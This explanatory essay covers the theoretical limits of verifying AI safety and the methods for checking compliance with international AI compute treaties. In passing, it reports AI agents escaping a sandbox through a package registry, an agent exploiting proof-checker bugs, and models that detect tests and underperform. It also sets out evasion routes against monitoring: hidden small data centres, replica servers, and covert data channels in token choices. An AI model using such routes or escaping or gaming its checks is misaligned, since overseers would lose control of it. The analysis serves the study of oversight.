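Turing's result is that no program *H* can take the code of any program *M* and any input *w*, always finish, and correctly answer whether *M* halts on *w*. If *H* existed, a programmer could write a program *G* that takes a program's code and uses *H* to check whether that program halts when given its own code as input. *G* then runs forever if *H* answers "halts" and stops if *H* answers "runs forever". When *G* runs on its own code, it does the opposite of whatever *H* answers about it, so *H* is wrong about *G* and cannot exist.

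In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs compute. Let *P* be a set containing some, but not all, of the functions that programs can compute. Then no program can decide, for every program *x*, whether the function that *x* computes is in *P*. Rice's theorem covers questions about a program's results, such as whether it ever outputs a password, but not questions about the code itself, such as whether it is under a thousand lines long.

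### An agent that is safe only if a puzzle has no solution

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no control method can reliably contain a superintelligent machine, using a short construction that connects the halting problem to safety.

1. Take any program *M*.
2. Build an agent that first runs *M* in a closed simulation, where *M* cannot affect anything outside.
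3. If *M* halts, the agent performs a forbidden act, such as deleting a hospital's records.

The agent eventually deletes the records if *M* halts, but never reaches the third step if *M* runs forever. It is therefore safe exactly when *M* runs forever. A checker that was always right about safety would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker can exist.

*M* can be an ordinary program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an agent that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden act if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved in November 2026, is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the agent would pass any test of reasonable length, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

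*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) sets out two conditions for the construction. Simulating *M* must not itself count as a violation, and it must not prevent the forbidden act afterwards. These conditions also help answer an objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024), which argues that Rice's theorem does not apply because two machines with identical outputs can differ in safety. For example, one machine could leak a secret by writing it in memory and erasing it before giving a harmless output. Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but the construction above does not use it. Fox also suspects that no general method can decide whether a machine is contained.

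### What a checker has to give up

An ideal checker would never approve an unsafe program, would approve every safe one, and would always give an answer. No checker can do all of this for all programs.

Even a checker that may run forever on some programs cannot approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. If it could, someone could run it alongside the program under examination and wait until either the checker approved the program or the program committed the forbidden act. One of these would always happen, so this procedure would correctly decide whether any program is safe, which is impossible.

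| Checker | Never approves an unsafe program | Approves every safe program | Always answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | Yes | No | Yes |
| Runs the program for an hour and approves it if nothing bad happens | No | Yes | Yes |
| Searches for a safety proof with no time limit | Yes | No | No |
| Linux's verifier for small programs that extend the kernel (eBPF), if free of bugs | Yes | No | Yes |

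Practical verifiers usually reject some safe programs. The eBPF verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so a programmer may have to rewrite a harmless one. A licensing authority could likewise refuse any system whose developer cannot prove the required property. The authority would turn away some safe systems, and a refusal would not be evidence that a system was dangerous.

Every checker that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve infinitely many safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a safe program that is only slightly longer than the checker. The program searches for the checker's approval of its own code and performs the forbidden act if it finds that approval. Approval would therefore make the program unsafe, so the checker never approves it, and the program never acts and is safe. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov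 Complexity*, reaches a similar limit by measuring how much information a system contains. But complexity alone does not make a program impossible to verify, because a program that stores a million random digits and does nothing with them is complex and obviously safe.

Ordinary programs seldom cause this problem. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, and a 128-step test caught every one known to be unsafe. This result gives little assurance if a capable AI writes the programs, because it could write one specifically to defeat the checker.

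Pérez-Acle's main theorem concerns two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs, in which a machine must be able to check the evidence for every entry. It assumes that programs can express any computation, have unlimited time and memory, and are judged only by their visible behaviour. If safety means never performing one specified operation, the rulebook of forbidden programs can be complete but the rulebook of permitted ones cannot. Neither rulebook can be complete if the rule is that a program's output must never depend on a secret, or that the program must eventually answer every request. For instance, an answer to one request doesn't show whether the next request will be answered.

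The paper draws modest, valid conclusions for people who write rules. Rule-makers can accept a cautious list that omits some safe programs, control programs while they run, or require something that a finite record can confirm. The last option needs care because a record can confirm that an agent filed a signed statement before acting, but the agent can still go on to do harm.

### Proving one system safe

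Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. Kang and Kim stress that it does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. The usual tool is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

Suppose an agent keeps a counter that starts at 0 and rises by 2 at every step, and it commits a forbidden act only if the counter equals 7. The agent runs forever, so no test can cover the whole run. But we can prove that it never commits the act, because the counter starts even, adding 2 keeps it even, and 7 is odd.

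Rice's theorem limits tools that have to judge every program, but a proof about one program can still be total. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a paper on teaching, misses this difference when it infers from the theorem that guarantees of "aligned" behaviour "can never be total". A system can also run any program and still have provable limits. The seL4 kernel, for example, is proved to stop one program from changing another's data without authorisation, whatever programs it runs. This counts against *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which argues from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably.

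Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems of 1931 limit what can be proved about individual programs. They apply to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. The first theorem implies that there are statements such a system can neither prove nor disprove, and that some safe programs have no safety proof in it. A designer who encounters such a program can often change it.

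By the second theorem, the system cannot prove its own consistency, so every safety proof depends on an assumption the system cannot justify. Kang and Kim explain why consistency is enough to trust a proof that something never happens. If the system proved that an agent never commits a forbidden act and the agent then committed one, the agent's steps up to that act would be a finite calculation that the system could also confirm, and the system would contradict itself.

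Mathematicians have studied the standard systems for about a century, so a bug in the checking software is more likely than a flaw in the systems themselves. Version 4.32.1 of the proof checker Lean fixed a bug that could have let it accept an invalid proof, and version 4.34.0 fixed three more. An OpenAI agent had used one of those three to derive a false statement in two different ways.

### Why finite memory is little help

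Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it takes no new input and runs for 2ⁿ steps without a forbidden act, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it will only repeat itself. A checker could therefore determine whether the machine will ever perform a forbidden act by running it for 2ⁿ steps.

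For a machine with 100 bits of memory, this means up to 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps. At a billion billion steps a second, the check would take about 40,000 years. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so the check is impractical even though the question is decidable in principle for a finite machine.

A checker that is always right, however sophisticated, must sometimes take roughly as long as running the program in a sandbox. Pérez-Acle considers a program with a limit of *T* steps that first runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that answers well within *T* steps is wrong about this program. Faster checkers must therefore make mistakes or leave some programs undecided.

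*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves a result about systems that take *m* yes-or-no inputs and are flexible enough to compute any logical formula on them. Checking that such a system never gives an unsafe output is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as checking that a formula with *m* variables is true in every case. In the worst case, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with *m*. Verifiers of neural networks face essentially the same difficulty.

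Yao concludes that society must limit what AI can do, accept risks it cannot rule out, or find methods that do not check behaviour against a specification. Yao justifies the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable AI with bad aims will seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to want a guarantee covering every input, but the theorem concerns the hardest *systems* to check, and designers choose which system to build. A clearly written sorting program is easy to verify, while a deliberately scrambled one that gives the same results may be almost impossible to verify.

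Two of Yao's other arguments are mistaken. One is that the safe settings of a neural network's weights occupy zero volume among all possible settings, because a tiny change can always push the network below the required safety margin. This fails for any network whose margin is larger than required. If the required margin is 1 and the network's margin is 1.5, every sufficiently small change leaves it above 1. Yao's own experiment also casts doubt on the claim, since 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

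The other argument assumes that only one possible function is safe. With four yes-or-no inputs, there are 65,536 functions that give a yes-or-no answer, so only one in 65,536 would be safe. But if a wrong answer is dangerous for only one of the 16 input combinations, half of those functions are safe.

### Systems designed for checking

Developers can design a system to have a given property from the start instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose starting from a few components proven to have the property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and developers can build an unlimited number of such systems.

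They also want every AI system to be certain to halt. A neural network that processes an input once always halts, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may not. A counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps guarantees that it halts. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, which the imaginary computer above could run through in two weeks. But that is the time for a single run, and checking every possible input of *L* bits would take 2ᴸ runs.

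Melo and colleagues' less demanding suggestion is an output filter, called a judge, that replaces any answer it rejects with a harmless one. The combined system provably never outputs anything the judge rejects, however badly the model inside behaves. They accept that defining harm for the judge is the main practical difficulty, and that a system that always halts can still be misaligned. The word "resolve" in their title is therefore too strong, but their central advice is sound.

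Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricted designs. They argued that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and take in the state of the world, so methods for restricted programs would be useless. However, their strict definition of containment requires a control to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A real container can block harmless actions too. A sandbox with no network connection can hold any program, though the program will be less useful inside it.

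Designers then only have to prove something about the sandbox, but the proof must cover every way out. Kang and Kim note that in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents escaped through a registry that supplied software packages. The people who tested the sandbox had treated the registry as only a way to fetch packages, but it could also send requests to other servers. A proof based on the same assumption would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

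### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is mainly about self-modification. It defines an AGI as a system that can perform any computation and modify itself without restriction. Safety can be any property of the system's outputs that some programs have and others lack. The paper concludes that, for a fixed system, no algorithm can certify safe behaviour infallibly, completely and with a reasonable amount of computation.

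A second theorem is about an update rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status after the update.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and hence that a verifiably safe AGI is out of reach. This does not follow, because the theorem rules out a verifier that works for all programs, not a proof about a particular program. Suppose a chess program adds a new opening to its memory every night. What it computes keeps changing, but if its code can output only legal moves, a short proof can establish that every future version will play legally.

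The paper's reply to Melo and colleagues has a similar gap. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can in principle decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, and then uses a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to show that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. But a regulator licensing one system on known hardware does not need a certificate that covers every configuration. A developer could also build an AI that does most human work but is not allowed to rewrite itself freely, although it would not count as an AGI under the paper's definition.

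Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AGI to supervise another does not remove the need for supervision, because any adequate supervisor would itself be an AGI that needs supervising. This is a serious problem for supervisors that rely on judgement, but less so for a proof checker, which stays small and simple however capable the system that wrote the proof is.

Self-modification does make verification harder in practice, because each new version needs its own proof. If a new version starts work before its check is finished, it runs without anyone knowing whether it is safe. The paper proposes pausing the system until the check is finished, and acknowledges that restricting the permitted updates would also avoid the second theorem. Developers could do both by installing an update only after a fixed checker has accepted a proof that it preserves safety. If the first version is safe, every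 later one is too, by the same reasoning as for the even counter. This approach delays updates and excludes useful ones that nobody can prove safe.

The hardest update to approve is one that replaces the checker. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent checker cannot prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same formal system or a stronger one. People would have to decide on other grounds whether to trust the new checker, which is a strong reason to keep the checker where the AI cannot rewrite it.

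## Checking chips and computation in another country

The theorems about verifying programs assume that the checker has access to the program. A state that wants to know whether a rival is complying with an AI treaty usually has access to neither the program nor the computer it runs on, and the rival controls the building that houses the computer, the power supply and the border.

Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the model passes an agreed set of safety tests. Each state then has four jobs:

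- find the other state's AI chips;
- show what the declared chips computed;
- rule out chips that the other state has not declared;
- confirm that the reported test results came from the model in question.

Baker and colleagues divide the work similarly and note that such a system is only about as strong as its weakest part. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false training record but a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a rational cheat will build a hidden data centre rather than falsify the record.

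### How many chips a violation takes

A large training run needs a lot of hardware, which is the main reason to hope that outsiders could notice one. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips rarely reach their peak in practice, so assume 40% utilisation. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

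*10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000 chips*

If better training methods cut the required compute tenfold, about 3,200 chips would be enough. A violator without those methods could also use 3,200 chips and wait about two and a half years.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. It puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts (MW). At that rate, the larger run would draw about 32 MW and the smaller one about 3.2 MW.

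Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A 10 MW site is unusual in having an array of cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A 1 MW site has the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. One of the four was a 3.2 MW site, the same power as our smaller run needs. This is one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

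Power monitoring also works less well for smaller data centres. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. A steady 32 MW load stands out in a utility's records, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Many more facilities could account for a 3.2 MW load. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study measures how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. The verifier also has to obtain the utility's records, and a violator could avoid the grid by building the data centre inside a power station.

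Customs officers would look for imports of chips that exceed what a country's declared sites need. A shipment of 32,000 chips might show up, but 3,200 chips fill only 400 eight-chip servers, which a smuggler could split among many small consignments. Customs data also don't cover chips that a country makes for itself. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. That would be enough for about 30 hidden clusters of 32,000 chips or 300 clusters of 3,200.

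A violator could also divide the work between sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, and it is unclear whether the technique can scale to them. If it can, 32 containers of 100 chips each could do the smaller run without any one attracting attention.

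Efficiency gains also make the compute thresholds in domestic laws less effective, but a domestic regulator can at least demand a company's records, while a foreign verifier first has to find the company.

### Where a chip is

A declared chip can help prove its location. Modern AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

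Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a landmark server to a chip and back, it spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can add delay by sending the signal on a detour but cannot remove the delay caused by distance. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but the verifier learns very little about its location from a slow one. To place a chip within 100 kilometres of a landmark server, the verifier needs a round trip of 1 millisecond or less, which requires a server that close to the chip.

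Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an evader could use unusually fast private links to make a chip seem closer than it is. This would fool a verifier who had subtracted a typical allowance for slow networks. The evader still could not exceed the limit set by the speed of light, which a cautious verifier should calculate for air because a radio link can be faster than fibre. At about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a 10-millisecond round trip places the chip within 1,500 kilometres. A more serious attack is to copy the chip's key onto a computer beside the landmark server, or to take over the server itself.

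Engineers have built a basic location check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate a cost of under $1 million for the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Ansari, citing the same underlying study, gives less than $1 million over several years. Either figure is a small fraction of the price of the hardware, since 32,000 H100s at $30,000 each cost almost $1 billion. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

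The method works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it cannot track chips in a lorry or a warehouse. Verifiers need physical checks for those chips and for any that stop responding. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One American computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 chips a year.

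Inspectors can also visit and read serial numbers, but they must check that the machines are real. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that equipment works, and suggest verifying a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically.

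Avellar and Grunewald designed these checks for American export controls, where the opponent is usually a smuggler. Under a treaty, the opponent could be a government that runs the customs service and can delay a courier or an inspector's visa. The other side would notice if the government did this very often, but the government could still gain time.

### Chips that nobody declared

In the late 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, concentrated its inspections in Iraq on known sites and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. A verifier who locates every declared chip to the nearest kilometre could similarly miss chips that were never declared.

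The most promising remedy is to track chips from the factory, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could count chips at these few points and follow each one until it is installed in a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work well for now, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

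A state could still declare most of its chips made before the treaty and hide the others, which would wear out slowly. At the replacement rate of the American computing centre, a hidden stock of a million chips would lose only 4,500 a year, and better training methods would let its owner do more with the remaining chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. Outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tried to conceal them. With concealment, outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Our larger run uses 32,000 chips, which is within that range.

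Hiding a data centre creates new evidence. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a violator might build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. The workers who dig the site and lay the pipes would then know about it. Baker and colleagues make the same point about underwater data centres. Only a few companies know how to build them, so a state that hires one gives that company's staff something to report.

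### What the declared chips computed

The verifier wants to know whether declared chips did the work their owner reported and whether they did anything else. The best-developed idea for checking the reported work is to repeat a small part of it. During training, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records the data used in between. The verifier picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved weights and compares the result with the next saved copy.

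The arithmetic is the same as for a clean run of tests. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, *k* random choices are all genuine with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so the chance of picking at least one false segment is

*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

If 1% of segments are false and 300 are chosen at random and rechecked, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of segments, so checking takes a smaller share of the compute as runs get longer. If our 90-day run on 32,000 chips had 100,000 segments, repeating 300 of them would take 0.3% of the original compute, about as much as 96 chips running for the same 90 days.

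The calculation assumes that the developer commits to all its records before it learns which ones the verifier will choose. Otherwise, it could prepare only those. The calculation also assumes that rechecking a false segment always exposes it. If forged segments pass half the time, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to about 78%. Forgeries could pass because repeated training rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a forger can try to stay within that tolerance. Even if every recheck is reliable, a developer that falsifies only one segment in 10,000 has a 97% chance of escaping detection in 300 checks.

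Even accurate records of declared work do not rule out other work on the same chips. To check for it, verifiers could measure the power the chips draw, estimate from that how much work they did, and subtract the declared work. Baker and colleagues expect these estimates to have substantial error margins. If a verifier can account for 90% of the work of a declared 32,000-chip cluster, the missing 10% equals the full output of 3,200 chips, exactly enough for our more efficient run. Tighter margins might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

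Software can also recognise AI training from measurements such as power and network use. Ansari cites a classifier that did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an owner who disguises training as, say, a weather simulation.

Verifiers could learn more from network taps, devices that copy some of the data passing between chips. A mismatch between this traffic and the declared work would suggest a false or missing declaration. Baker and colleagues explain that taps could be added to the links between servers in existing data centres, but that tapping every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware. Taps are also useless if the traffic is encrypted and the verifier lacks the key.

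Most of these methods need a computer that both sides trust, because the repeated work involves the inspected state's secret models. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster that the two sides guard together. The verifier supplies and protects the chips so that it can trust their results, while the inspected state controls what information leaves the cluster.

### Secure chips and zero-knowledge proofs

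A chip could also provide evidence of what it did, which would give a more direct view than any other method. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. Confidential Computing lets several parties supply encrypted data to a program they have all agreed on, and the hardware then signs the result. Baker and colleagues explain how a chip with these features could certify that a particular model came from particular code and data.

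The inspected state owns the chip and may have years to attack it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module from Intel. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and its rival AMD. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Ansari notes that Confidential Computing on Nvidia's chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, whereas frontier training uses thousands.

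Ansari argues that a treaty does not need tamper-proof chips. Even a state with an excellent laboratory could not open and alter thousands of chips one at a time, and inspectors who took a random sample might find the altered ones. Sabotage at the design stage or in the factory is more dangerous, because one hidden change would reach every chip.

Some researchers want chips that count their own operations, which would be the most direct check on a compute limit. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and the chip's built-in software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions of such features, and wide deployment would take another four years.

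A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need to trust the chip. It proves cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the input data. A state could in principle prove that it trained a model within the limit without showing anyone the model. Ansari, relying on an analysis from 2023, reports that these proofs take too much computation for training on this scale. Even if producing one took only a thousand times as much compute as the original run, a proof for our 32,000-chip run would occupy 32 million chips for 90 days, more than the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Repeating a random 0.3% of the run gives weaker assurance, but states could supply the compute for it.

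### Recording everything that leaves a data centre

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. All traffic would pass through the gateway, which would record a hash of it, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

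1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's address label that could carry a hidden message. The two sides generate the random values for this together, so neither can choose them.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals very little.
3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only these to the verifier. An optical splitter, a passive part that divides a beam of light, gives the inspected state its own copy of the signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
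4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The inspected state has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that it produces the same hash.

The main advantage is that the two sides do not need to trust the same processor, because each uses its own equipment and watches the other's through the splitters. The sampling formula applies here too. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records were misreported, 3,200 challenges would reveal it with 96% confidence.

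Nobody has built the gateway yet. The results so far are estimates and a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of outgoing data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

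They also found a way for the operator to leak large amounts of data. A language model often has several nearly equal choices for its next word, and tiny rounding differences can determine which one it picks. The operator could steer these choices to encode a hidden message, and the verifier would see only normal variation. The message could carry about a tenth of a bit per token (a word or part of a word). At full speed, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would close this leak, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in 2026 that is meant to do this with little loss of speed.

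The gateway mainly prevents the results of secret work from leaving, and does much less to prevent the work itself. A secret model that solved a military problem might need to send out only a page of text. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator could send about a kilobit a day just by choosing when to fake a hardware failure, so the page would take a few weeks. They accept that detecting the secret computation itself would require other methods. The design also assumes that nobody carries data out on a disk.

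### People who might talk

Three of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' plan rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. These layers need little new technology and can reveal any kind of violation, including attempts to tamper with the technical checks.

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%, compared with 26% for a team of 30. Both figures are probably too high, because a state that broke a treaty would choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. The chance of a report will also fall as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know what the chips are doing.

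Rewards can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties that follow from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe how three people exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. But a reward from abroad is a weak incentive for someone whose own government would treat the report as treason. Both groups of researchers recommend regular in-person meetings between verifiers and staff, so that a government cannot simply block the reporting channel.

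People may accidentally reveal a violation in interviews, because a large group finds it hard to tell the same lie in detail. Intelligence agencies do not need the suspected state's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. Countries without strong intelligence agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

Physical inspections also have a long record in arms control. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects. A similar rule for AI would let verifiers follow up on a satellite image or a tip, if the suspected state let them in.

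### What exists and what is still a proposal

| Method | What it can establish | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres exist | In use | Unreliable below about 10 MW |
| Customs and shipping records | Where chips were sent | In use for export controls | Forged papers, home-made chips |
| Site inspections | Which chips are in a known building | In use for export controls | Replica equipment, high labour costs |
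| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know of | In use in other fields | Small, loyal teams |
| Location by signal delay | A chip is within a certain distance | Prototype; Nvidia is developing a product | Stolen keys, chips that do not answer |
| Secure chip features | What a chip ran | On sale, but not secure enough for a treaty | Flaws that owners cannot repair |
| Repeating random segments | Training records are genuine | Research protocols | Forgeries within the error margin |
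| Power sensors and internal network taps | Declared work accounts for a cluster's activity | Proposals that use some existing parts | Wide error margins, hardware redesign |
| Fingerprinting gateway | Outgoing data match the declared work | Design and software simulation | Messages hidden in a model's output |
| Secure on-chip counters | How many operations a chip performed | Proposal | Years of development and replacement |
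| Zero-knowledge proofs of frontier training | Training followed a rule | Proposal | Excessive computing cost |

The methods in use mostly find buildings and people, while methods for showing what a chip computed are mostly prototypes or proposals. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and likewise found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature.

Researchers disagree about which methods should carry the weight. Besides the three that rely on people, Baker and colleagues' six layers are secure chip features, network taps and analog sensors such as power meters. They argue that each layer, once fully developed, could do the whole job by itself, so that several together would provide backup. They treat satellite images and inspections for hidden clusters as mere supplements, because a determined state could evade them. Wasil and colleagues put satellites and inspections among their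 ten main methods, which they sort by whose permission a verifier needs:

- **Nobody's:** satellite and aerial sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- **The suspected state's:** inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- **Chipmakers' and their governments':** location tracking, and chips that report forbidden uses.

The longer list is more useful to a government that has no treaty yet, because the government can start on the first five methods immediately. Baker and colleagues' layers are a better guide to what a treaty would eventually need.

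The most hopeful timetable comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study from July 2025. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about computation in data centres if they adopted them immediately, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think states can already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal, and they expect detailed rules on AI weapons to remain very hard to check. Their plan would add simple verification devices to existing data centres and create one data centre that all sides have checked, so it could move faster than plans that wait for a new generation of chips.

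Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals, including those from Baker, Harack and Wasil and their colleagues. They found that the proposals paid more attention to monitoring known chips than to controlling new ones or finding hidden ones. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers can spread training over small data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would make hidden sites hardest to find. Harack and colleagues' timetable is plausible for declared data centres, but for undeclared ones a treaty's success would depend mainly on how soon states began to track chips from the factory and how many chips were already missing by then.

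### Whether the test ran on the right model

Our imagined treaty also requires a safety test, and a state could cheat by testing a harmless model and deploying a dangerous one. To prevent this, the developer could first give the verifier a hash of the model's weights. The test would run on secure chips or in the jointly guarded cluster, which would sign a certificate listing the hash, the test version and the score. After release, the verifier could randomly sample the deployed model's answers and check that the certified weights produce them.

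During the test, the developer wants to protect the weights, while the verifier wants to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Confidential Computing is meant to protect both. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to a result as short as "pass" or "fail", so that the verifier cannot use hidden questions to extract much about the model. AISI has tried such technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. The partners in that pilot were willing, and a rival state would attack the hardware much harder.

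Wasil and colleagues left the verification of model evaluations to later research, and methods for it remain less developed than those for locating chips. One difficulty is that a state could switch off the model's filters after the test without changing the hash of the weights. The certificate would have to cover the filters, tools and instructions as well as the weights, and verifiers would have to keep checking them after release.

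Even a perfect certificate shows only that a particular model got a particular score. Suppose verifiers confirm that a state trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, using only chips at a declared site, and that the model passed the agreed test of whether it could help make biological weapons. The state has kept the treaty, but the model could still be dangerous if it detected the test and performed below its ability, if the test missed an important step in making a weapon, or if the main danger was its ability to hack, which the treaty did not mention.

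## Secrecy, sovereignty and time limits in international agreements

A state may refuse a check even if it accepts that the check would work. Equipment that can detect what a rival's chips computed might also reveal the rival's military plans or trade secrets. A government that catches another state cheating may also have no good response. Domestic regulators face milder versions of these problems when they deal with foreign companies.

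### Regulating a company in another country

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that place models on the EU market. Most of them must appoint a representative there, who keeps their technical documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. But the EU's main leverage is a developer's European business. American courts traditionally refuse to collect other governments' penalties, so the Commission would have to collect any fine from money and property within its reach. OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot to lose in Europe, while a developer that gives its model away and has no European office has very little.

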